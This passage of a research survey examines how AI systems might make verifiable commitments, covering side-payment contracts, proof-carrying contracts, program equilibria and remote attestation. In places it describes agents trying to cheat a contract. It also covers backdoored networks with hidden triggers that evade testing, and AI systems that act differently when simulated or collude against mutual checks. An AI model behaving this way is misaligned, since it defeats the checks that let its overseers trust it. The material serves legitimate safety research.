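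A variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting against a cooperator pays 3.5 instead of 3, shows why. If both players sign the earlier contract, in which each pays the other 2 points for cooperating, both will still cooperate and get 2. But if they make their offers separately, Row can do better by changing its offer. Row promises to pay Column a ruinous sum if Row cooperates, which guarantees that Row will defect. It also promises to pay Column 1.1 points for cooperating anyway. Column now gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and Row gets 2.4.

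Column could use the same trick. Each player can secure almost 2.5 points this way, but mutual cooperation gives them only 4 in total, so at least one will always want to change its offer. If defecting against a cooperator instead earns only 3 points, the trick secures at most 2, and cooperation remains possible.

A contract that both must sign avoids this problem. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players can also do better in some respects by taking turns making offers than by making them at the same time. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) studies a mediator-like process that receives players' offers and can end the offer stage and enforce the payments.

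### Contracts that require a proof for every action

A smart contract controls only what happens on a blockchain, but an AI agent may also send documents, book hotels or use someone else's password. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to bind an agent in such tasks. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is valid. Checking the proof is easy, so most of the work falls on the agent, which has to find it.

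In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may have its own reasons to prefer certain hotels.

1. **The parties write the clauses.** The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the family's passport only to the consulate. It may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, given by an AI model and prompt that both sides choose in advance.
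2. **They set the ending.** The agency earns €300 once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass, the family gets this money back.
3. **They check the Airlock and hand over what it will protect.** The Airlock holds the passport and the €300 in escrow. Both sides confirm which software it is running by remote attestation, a hardware-backed proof that they can check from a distance.
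4. **The agent proposes an action with a proof.** The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier claim.
5. **The Airlock checks the proof.** If the proof fails, nothing happens and the agent receives an error message. It can then correct the proof or try something else.
6. **The agent proves that it has finished.** The Airlock then starts the payment without asking the family for approval, so the family can't withhold it.

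The paper describes an agent that tries to cheat. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. It then books a hotel with a rating of 8 for €900. Later it reads an email in which a supposed visa office asks for the passport, but the Airlock blocks the transfer because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock also rejects a request for payment while the visa is still pending.

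To state what the agent must prove, let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses, and let D(s, s′) mean that the proposed action, starting in s, could lead to s′, even briefly. The agent has to prove that

C(s) and D(s, s′) together imply C(s′),

for every s that fits what the agent can see and every possible s′. With €900 already committed, it can prove this for a booking that will cost at most €1,000, but not for one that might cost €1,200. It must also prove that the tool's description covers the action at all, since otherwise the condition would hold trivially. And because things may change while the agent prepares its proof, the proof has to allow for a set number of routine updates by the Airlock. After that it expires.

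### What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for any agent, even a malicious one, at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including while an action is under way. The Airlock pays out only if the goal has been met, and a contract with a deadline begins to close by that deadline. They also wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

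These guarantees rest on several assumptions, which the parties must be able to trust:

- **The checker.** It must accept only valid proofs.
- **The Airlock.** It must run as designed. Remote attestation lets the parties check this, but they then depend on the hardware that produces the attestation.
- **Isolation.** The agent must have no other way to affect what the contract protects. If it also had the family's bank password, it could spend money without a proof.
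- **Models of the tools.** The description of each tool must cover everything it might do. If a hotel can add a fee that the model leaves out, a valid proof won't keep the trip within budget.
- **Records and clauses.** The Airlock's records must match the world, and the clauses must express what the parties want. An agent could satisfy a badly written contract with a flight and a hotel in different cities.

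The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the job. If the agent can't find a proof in time, the action doesn't go ahead, even if it would have been safe. Ciliberto and colleagues say that a practical evaluation would have to measure how often agents find the proofs and complete useful work, and what resources this takes. They leave that to later work.

The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper. This limits its usefulness for two powerful AI systems. An Airlock can control the agent inside it and the assets it holds, but a system that promises not to attack may have other copies and machines outside. To bind the whole system, the parties would have to put every means of attack under the Airlock's control.

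### Choosing between the devices

Leskelä suggests that promises and threats may need different devices. Many ways of proving an intention require the other side to inspect a program or follow a training process. A trading partner has a reason to make that effort, but the target of a threat may refuse to look. Simple automatic devices are an exception because anyone can understand them at a glance. A contract that both parties must sign suits promises better than threats, but an agreement can still harm outsiders, as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two systems could use a contract to commit themselves to a joint threat against a third.

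| Device | Range | Main costs | Can the parties undo it? | Promises or threats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic device | A few simple triggers | False alarms | Not easily, or it would not bind | Mostly threats |
| Delegate | Wide, if the delegate is capable | Proving the delegate's goals and keeping them fixed | Yes, unless the principal gives up control | Both |
| Merged goals or joint successor | Everything the parties hand over | Checking the successor and the handover | Probably not | Promises |
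| Smart contract | Funds and facts that the program can read | Locked funds, fees and reliable reports | Only if the program allows it | Both |
| Proof-carrying contract | Any precise condition on what the Airlock controls | Writing clauses, modelling tools and finding proofs | It ends at settlement or under agreed conditions | Mostly promises |

In the two-period example, the right device for B's promise depends on the resource. If it is money, the parties could put it in a smart contract that pays A 0.6 when the second period begins. If it is computing time, the Airlock could control access to the machines. But if B could later seize the money or the machines by force, neither device would hold. B would then have to merge with A or give up some of its future strength.

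## Making a commitment depend on the other agent's program

A promise to cooperate if the other side cooperates has a clear meaning when the other side moves first. When both sides move at the same time, a pair of such promises can leave the outcome undetermined. Suppose Row and Column each announce, "I cooperate if you are bound to cooperate." Each is then bound only if the other is, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are consistent with the announcements.

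The result becomes definite if each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. Anyone can then find out what the two announcements amount to by running the programs, provided that they always finish and choose an action. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and called their solution a program equilibrium. It is a set of programs, each able to read the others, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. If U(π, σ) is Row's payoff when Row submits program π and Column submits program σ, Row's part of the condition is

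U(π′, σ) ≤ U(π, σ) for every program π′ that Row could submit instead.

A pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium if neither Row nor Column can gain by submitting a different program. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can switch to defection without changing Column's action. Here Column's program reads the program Row submits, so a switch by Row can also change Column's action.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

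The simplest cooperative program just compares two texts:

```
read the opponent's source code
if it is identical to this program's source code: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

If Row and Column both submit this program, each gets 2. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the programs sustain cooperation in a game played only once, without a deposit or a court.

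Any difference between the two programs' texts breaks the arrangement. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment added to one program's code. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the same failure between two communities that write slightly different versions of the program. To avoid this, rival AI developers would have to agree on every character in advance and install every update at the same moment.

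### Cooperating when there is a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the opponent's code does, however its author wrote it. Mihály Bárász and five co-authors proposed such a program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with a limited search, which they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

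```
DUPOC, with search limit k:
    read the opponent's source code
    go through every possible text of up to k characters
    if one is a valid proof that the opponent
        cooperates with this program: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC. DUPOC cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will cooperate, so it never gets a payoff of 0.

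The limit k matters even in easy cases. If k is 10 characters, DUPOC defects against a program that always cooperates, because no proof is that short. A limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be more than enough.

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. They may seem bound to defect, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Such a proof would apparently have to show that Row's program proves that Column's program proves that Row's program proves something, and so on forever, and no finite proof could contain that chain. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and about 95% of them wrongly answered that both would defect.

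### How Löb's theorem resolves the circle

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". If C has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The formal system can establish this from the code of the two programs:

if C is provable, then C is true.

Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C. A proof of C therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

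The argument avoids an endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself. Call it S:

S: "If S is provable, then both programs cooperate."

Logicians know how to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic. The rest takes four steps.

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable.
2. S and the fact that S is provable together imply that both programs cooperate. The system can therefore prove C.
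3. Each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and a proof of C provides one. Both programs would find it and cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S is provable, then both programs cooperate. But this is exactly what S claims, so these steps amount to a proof of S. S is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

The third step depends on how the programs respond to a proof. If one of them always defected, the step would fail, and DUPOC would find no proof and defect too. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, connects Löb's theorem to Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof. When C is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a system able to prove its own consistency can also prove a contradiction.

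Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version for searches limited to proofs of length at most k. A single proof covers every k above some threshold, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k down. A trillion takes only 13 digits to write, so as k increases, it soon exceeds the length of the proof.

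If a program searches for the proof by going through all texts in alphabetical order, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Developers could have both programs try the known proof first, which would let them finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut works only for opponents whose designs the developers have already analysed.

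### What proof-based programs can and cannot do

FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with versions that use a different formal system. A similar argument covers programs that act partly at random. If each of two programs cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates at least that often, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or 90% when q is 0.95.

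The default action turns out to be crucial. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It sounds friendlier than DUPOC, but two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large. The statement "both programs defect" now makes itself true in the same way as C did before. With the payoffs used here and a large k, the programs score as follows:

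| | Always cooperate | Always defect | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| CUPOD | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Critch and colleagues conjectured the result of DUPOC against CUPOD but could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved it for their own formal system. CUPOD is DUPOC with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In their system, swapping the names of the two actions turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its swapped version must take opposite actions when they meet. DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates, because CUPOD would then exploit it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean.

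Critch and colleagues argue that institutions should switch to a DUPOC-like policy before they reveal how they work. Two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If both become transparent, each may defect because it expects the other to.

DUPOC also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, another design from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, defects against such a program and earns the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

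Limited searches make PrudentBot's extra check difficult. To show that DUPOC would defect against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to prove that DUPOC's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of up to k characters cannot always establish that another search of up to k characters fails. Whether the proofs needed in cases like this are short enough depends on an open problem in logic. A program may therefore be willing to cooperate and still face defection because its cooperation takes too long to prove. Developers who want DUPOC to cooperate with their program have a reason to keep its code simple.

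### Running the other program

Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running a program is easier because it requires no understanding of how the program works. But if each program simply ran the other and copied the result, every simulation would contain another simulation, and the process would never end. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed stopping it at random:

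```
with probability ε (epsilon): cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent's program against this one
           and copy its action
```

When two copies of this program meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Every program up the chain then copies that action, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

To see why an opponent would do best to cooperate, suppose that it cooperates with probability p, both in the simulation and in the real game. Row's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used here, cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

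1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's payoff increases with p, so its best reply is to always cooperate. For example, when ε is 0.05, the opponent gets 2 by always cooperating and 1.1 by always defecting. If ε is exactly 1/2, the opponent gets 2 whatever it does, so cooperating is still a best reply.

Cooperation in the repeated game described earlier has the same threshold, because the chance of another round, δ, must be at least 1/2. Oesterheld proved that the two games correspond. Each simulation acts like an earlier round, and 1 − ε, the chance of another simulation, corresponds to δ.

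Stopping at random makes the program slightly exploitable. When ε is 0.05, it cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.95 instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. A greater risk is that the opponent might behave differently in a simulation. The formal model rules this out because a program cannot tell whether it is being simulated, but a real AI system that could tell might cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the game.

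### Which outcomes simulation can reach

Simulating the other agent's program once is sometimes not enough to deter cheating. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends the money, it doubles to $6, and player 2 then either keeps everything or returns $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run returns the $4. Player 2's program could then return the $4 at random, 75% of the time. It would receive the $6 in 75% of games and keep an average of $3 each time, so it would earn $2.25 per game on average. A program that always returned the $4 would earn only $2. Player 1's program can remove this advantage by running two independent simulations and sending the money only if both return the $4. The random program then earns about $1.69 per game, and player 2 does best by always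 returning the money.

Oesterheld's program may never halt when there are three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, new simulations can start faster than existing ones finish. With ε at 0.05, the process halts only about 5% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number of steps and then run the other programs as if they were at earlier steps. The depth of the simulations can then only decrease, so the programs finish. The programs also need to store and reuse their results, because otherwise the average running time can be infinite.

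If these programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any average payoffs that the players could produce by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, the programs cannot sustain some of these payoffs.

In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a split of 9 each. Suppose the first pirate's program defects at random in three-quarters of games. The other two programs detect defection through simulation about as often, but not necessarily in the games where it really happens or in the same games as each other. The first pirate therefore averages at least 10.66 pieces however the others respond, more than the 10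 it would get by cooperating. Shared random numbers prevent this because all the programs then detect the same deviation, and they can punish any program that uses private random numbers instead.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no program that relies only on simulation can secure full cooperation among the pirates. This limitation doesn't affect the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. They show that simulation is enough, even without shared random numbers, in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount.

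### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs program equilibria can produce. As Cooper and colleagues state his theorem, these are all the payoffs that the players can produce by each choosing an action, at random if necessary, and that give each player at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the others try to minimize what it gets. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player facing a defector can always defect too. To sustain the equilibrium payoffs, each program plays its part if the other player's program is the expected one, and otherwise punishes that player.

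Economists call such a result a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games. Adam Kalai and three colleagues published a folk theorem for conditional commitments in 2010. According to Critch and colleagues, Kalai's group had human institutions in mind, such as firms that compete on price or sign contracts. Players in the 2010 model can choose a commitment device at random and decide whether others may read it, while Tennenholtz lets the programs themselves act at random.

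These theorems show that conditional commitments can sustain cooperation, but they can sustain many worse outcomes too. All of the following are program equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| What the programs do when they recognise each other | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Column cooperates and Row defects 40% of the time | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Row cooperates and Column defects 40% of the time | 1.2 | 2.4 |
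| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

In the second row of the table, Column accepts frequent defection by Row because Row's program would always defect if Column submitted any other program, leaving Column with at most 1. Readable programs let the players enforce such a bargain, but they do not determine which bargain the players choose.

The players may also choose incompatible programs. Suppose that in Chicken, Row's program yields only if Column's program accepts a fair outcome of 2 each, but Column's program demands 3 for Column and 1 for Row. If each program stands firm when the other rejects its terms, both players get 0. Either program would have worked well against a compatible one. Some researchers therefore propose programs that renegotiate after such a clash.

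Duclaux and colleagues counted the equilibria among eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, unconditional programs and one based on tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, everyone cooperates and gets 2. In the second, players cooperate with each other 11 times in 18 and average 1.5. In the third, everyone defects and gets 0. DUPOC had a share of at least one-ninth in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appeared in all of them.

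They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, as in the CoopEval simulation described earlier. Every population ended in full cooperation, though the share fell to 97.5% when they added two more programs. This suggests that competition could lead to a good equilibrium even though bad ones exist. But the result depends on which programs are available at the start, and two powerful AI systems may have to choose their programs once, with no chance to adapt. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that cooperation is harmful between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. This is one reason the researchers study programs that have only partial information about each other.

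### Language models that read and write programs

Until recently, people designed nearly all the programs in this field by hand. LLM agents can now write their own and read their opponents'. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. In the hardest version, they removed all comments and replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

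The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the original strategies and 84.2% of the scrambled ones. Most models needed to reason step by step to do well. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score of Mistral Small, a small model, from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. The models made more mistakes with strategies that act at random.

These scores are impressive for reading unfamiliar code, but they are too low for a commitment that depends on the reader. DUPOC never cooperates on the basis of a false proof, whereas a reader that is wrong about one program in eight will sometimes cooperate with a defector. The average may also understate the danger, because researchers assembled this library to study the game, not to fool a language model. A developer who wanted to cheat could test many programs on the same model and submit one that it misreads. The test was also easier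 than the task an agent would face, because it covered only how each strategy treats an unconditional cooperator. To rely on a conditional commitment, an agent has to predict how the other program will respond to the agent's own program.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Between stages, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid, earning 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and losing 2 when the other player takes one. One group of agents had instructions only to maximize their payoff, a second had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third had permission to deceive.

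All three groups generally earned the most when they played against the honest agents. The honest agents lost only a moderate number of points to the others, and the agents allowed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. These results are encouraging for honest agents, but they come from a single model and ten matches per pairing.

Whether readable code caused the cooperation is less clear. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the record of past moves. The agents did use the code between stages, since GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found only 9.9% of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But they may have cooperated mainly because they would meet again. A one-round game, or a comparison group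 that could not see the code, would help separate the two explanations.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated competition between the three groups. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximized their payoff took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the honest or the deceptive agents. These results are less reassuring than the near-universal cooperation that Duclaux and colleagues found with programs whose behaviour they had worked out in advance.

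Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, approach the problem from machine learning. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and ideally it would take the other agent's policy into account. This is difficult with neural networks, which store policies as millions of numbers that another agent cannot interpret. Lin and colleagues therefore write policies as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and improves it using game scores and tests of whether the code runs properly. They report that this method solves several standard coordination games and a task in which agents on a grid cooperate to gather food.

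Those tasks reward agents for working together, so they are not a strong test of commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a method that looks only for the best reply to the opponent's current program could destroy cooperation. Suppose both players start with DUPOC. Row loses nothing by switching to a simpler program that always cooperates. Column's best reply to that program is to always defect, and Row's best reply is then to defect too. To sustain cooperation, each player has to keep a program that would punish defection, even while a simpler one would earn just as much. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which agents that learned by trial and error and could see each other's policies also did not settle on cooperation.

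## Verifying what an opaque system has committed to

DUPOC and similar programs work only if the code a player reads is the code that will act, and if reading or running that code shows what it will do. A rival's neural network may not meet either condition. Suppose system A shows system B a network and promises that this network alone will manage the computing time they share. B has to check that A is running that network and that the network will divide the time as A claims. B also has to make sure that A can't replace or bypass the network and hasn't already arranged something in the outside world that would defeat the deal.

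### Checking which program is running

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used remote attestation in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* to let an AI agent's developer prove that a safety filter had screened a reply.

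1. When the filter program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. After producing a reply, the program requests a signed document that contains this fingerprint and a hash of the user's message and the reply.
3. The user checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published code, and checks that the message and reply match.

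In simulated attacks, these checks caught all ten changes to the filter's code, all 100 altered documents and all 100 altered replies. The protection made the system 34% slower on average and required a machine that cost 18.5 times as much per hour.

The proof covers only what the hardware measured, which here was the filter. The agent itself stayed private and used a language model run by an outside company. The content-safety filter caught only 54% of unsafe material in the researchers' test, and a dishonest developer can study its public code to find replies that get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against treating proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

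Attestation also makes the parties depend on the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes attestation as evidence that a machine launched approved software, and notes that its strength depends on the hardware's design, an up-to-date list of approved versions and trust in the vendor. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol that lets programs on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other, so two AI systems need not use the same vendor. But each side then has to trust the other's vendor, and a system able to steal a vendor's signing key could forge attestations from that vendor's hardware.

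### What the weights don't reveal

Attestation can confirm that nobody has changed a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. It doesn't show B what the network will do. DUPOC needs a proof about how its opponent will respond to it. The weights determine every response through a long calculation, but they don't supply that proof. B can run the network to find its response to any one message, but B can't test every message, because 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can be combined in 10⁴⁰⁰ ways.

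Leskelä points out that no one could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that we mostly don't understand even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty for AI. Researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not the exact strength of each connection, whereas B would have every weight and could run an exact copy.

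Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network. Leskelä distinguishes methods that explain a finished network from designs that are easier to understand from the start, such as modular ones. She expects the first to be laborious and the second to limit what a system can do, a serious drawback when systems compete. An agent could also use a trustworthy module for a dishonest purpose. The interpretability work she cites is from 2018 and 2019, so her doubts about particular methods may be out of date. Her more general point still holds, because explaining a network's past decisions is not the same as predicting what it will do in a particular negotiation.

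One reply is that B can test the network without understanding it. If A binds itself to a fixed network, B can run copies of it through thousands of simulated deals, including some in which A would gain by breaking its promise. If the network keeps the promise in each of 3,000 independent runs, B can be 95% confident that the network would break it in less than about 0.1% of deals of that kind.

The last condition is the weak point. As Duclaux and colleagues note, if B sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, A can change the program's behaviour on every other input without B noticing. For example, A could train the network to keep the promise unless a message contains a particular 20-digit number, which random tests would almost certainly miss. Tests deter cheating only if the network can't distinguish them from real interactions.

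Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action the first player wants. Then, as long as the players don't choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

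The reply works much better if B can limit what reaches the network. Suppose a simple attested program passes on only a number of hours from 1 to 1,000 and one of 100 priority levels. B can then test all 100,000 possible inputs. If the network doesn't act at random or remember earlier requests, these tests will show B how it responds to every input it can receive. But such a network can handle only simple requests.

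### Cooperating on partial information

Duclaux and colleagues also study partial access to the other program's code. In their model, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a list of the programs it might be facing and the probability of each.

They used the same eight programs and Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as in their work on fully readable code. Besides DUPOC, CUPOD, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, there are four programs that run the opponent to see how it treats others:

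- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against the constant cooperator and copies what it does.
- DBot runs the opponent against the constant defector and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both constant programs.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with the constant defector. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with the constant cooperator or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

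Each program works out what it would do against every opponent on its list. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, a threshold the researchers call the program's caution. For example, suppose DUPOC assigns a 60% probability to facing another DUPOC and 40% to facing the constant defector. It cooperates if α is 0.5 but defects if α is 0.8. When α is 0.5, DUPOC loses its guarantee against exploitation, because the opponent may be the defector.

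The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average:

t = 1 − (remaining uncertainty ÷ initial uncertainty).

Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so t = 1/3 corresponds to one answer. Programs that behaved alike were hard to tell apart in one set of experiments, as were programs with similar code in the other. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

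| Caution α | When similar behaviour causes confusion | When similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers also simulated populations in which higher-earning programs spread. At or above these thresholds, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both players cooperated only about a fifth of the time.

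Programs that accept some risk can cooperate with far less than the full information needed by programs that require certainty. Verification would be harder in practice. In the model, the opponent is always one of eight known programs, and the belief about which one it is never ranks another program above the true one. A real rival's network could be almost anything, and a cheat would try to disguise it. The sharp thresholds also assume a particular answer to an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. If that answer is wrong, high transparency still produces cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear and disappear at lower levels of transparency.

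Even a very accurate inspection can leave one system unsure whether another has kept a commitment. Suppose A can lock its machines before B decides whether to trade. Locking them lowers A's payoff by 1, and trading raises it by 2. B gains 2 from trading if the machines are locked and loses 1 if they aren't. If B can see whether they are locked, A locks them and B trades. Now suppose B relies instead on an inspection that is wrong 1% of the time. If B were certain that A always locks, it would dismiss a bad result as an error and trade anyway. But then A could gain 1 by not locking, so B can't be certain that A always locks.

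*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of committing first. In this example, that is true only if neither side acts at random. In another equilibrium, A locks 98% of the time, B trades after every good result and about half of the bad ones, and A earns 0.99 on average, almost as much as with a perfect inspection. B can also solve the problem by binding itself in advance to refuse to trade after a bad result. A then earns 0.98 if it locks and 0.02 if it doesn't.

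### Replacement, bypassing and earlier preparations

An attestation shows what is running now, but A could replace the network tomorrow. Jin and colleagues produce a new proof for every reply, which works when the user can check each reply before relying on it. Another approach is to make replacing the network useless. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), trusted hardware can also seal stored data cryptographically. If the keys to the shared machines are sealed to the approved program's fingerprint, a different program can't unseal them.

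The parties then need a rule for updates. If both have to approve each new version, B could refuse an urgent repair until A pays. If neither can change anything, security flaws can never be fixed. And if A's other abilities grow quickly, the old network may no longer be able to manage what A has promised to share.

A can also turn off the machine. This does little harm if A promised not to use the computing time for itself, because A still can't use it without the keys. But if A promised to deliver something, turning off the machine breaks the promise.

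Like the Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an attested program can't stop A from using copies or machines outside it. Monitoring what an agent does, as well as what it runs, is a partial remedy. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes to certify whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, and to look for patterns across agents that share a computer cluster. This can reveal a violation, but it doesn't cover machines outside the cluster.

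Preparations that A makes in the outside world are even harder to detect. Leskelä observes that even after fully inspecting an agent's internal structure, it would take a lot of effort to make sure that the agent hadn't secretly changed something in its environment beforehand. B can examine A's purchases, records and earlier software, but A may know where B won't think to look. Leskelä considers it a fundamental question how hard it is to hide intentions carefully compared with detecting them from behaviour and history, and nobody knows the answer for advanced AI systems.

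B can rely less on the answer by changing the terms. A could forfeit its deposit whenever anyone breaks into the shared machines, so B would not have to trace the break-in to A. However, B might stage a break-in to collect the deposit, so the money should go to a third party.

### Relying on others to check

If B can't judge A's network, an arbitrator that A and B build together, as Leskelä describes, might be able to. It is unclear how much more computing power the arbitrator would need than the parties have. Leskelä expects it would have to rely partly on an agent's origins and history, and on small inconsistencies the agent had failed to cover up.

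AI developers could build the arbitrator in advance, or the AI systems could build it early on. A single system that others already trusted might also take on the role in return for security and resources. Leskelä hopes the builders could add minimal rules against aggression, so that nobody could use the arbitrator for extortion. But the parties couldn't read the arbitrator either, so they would have to trust it because they had watched one another build it.

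The costs could be prohibitive. In the earlier two-period example, a binding deal saved the parties 0.2. An arbitrator that cost 10 to run would need more than 50 deals of that size to be worthwhile, and there might be too few left once the parties had made the most valuable ones. Leskelä thinks they might need an arbitrator only early on, because a shortage of valuable deals would probably mean that the systems had already settled into a fairly cooperative state. This assumes that the existing deals would hold without further checks.

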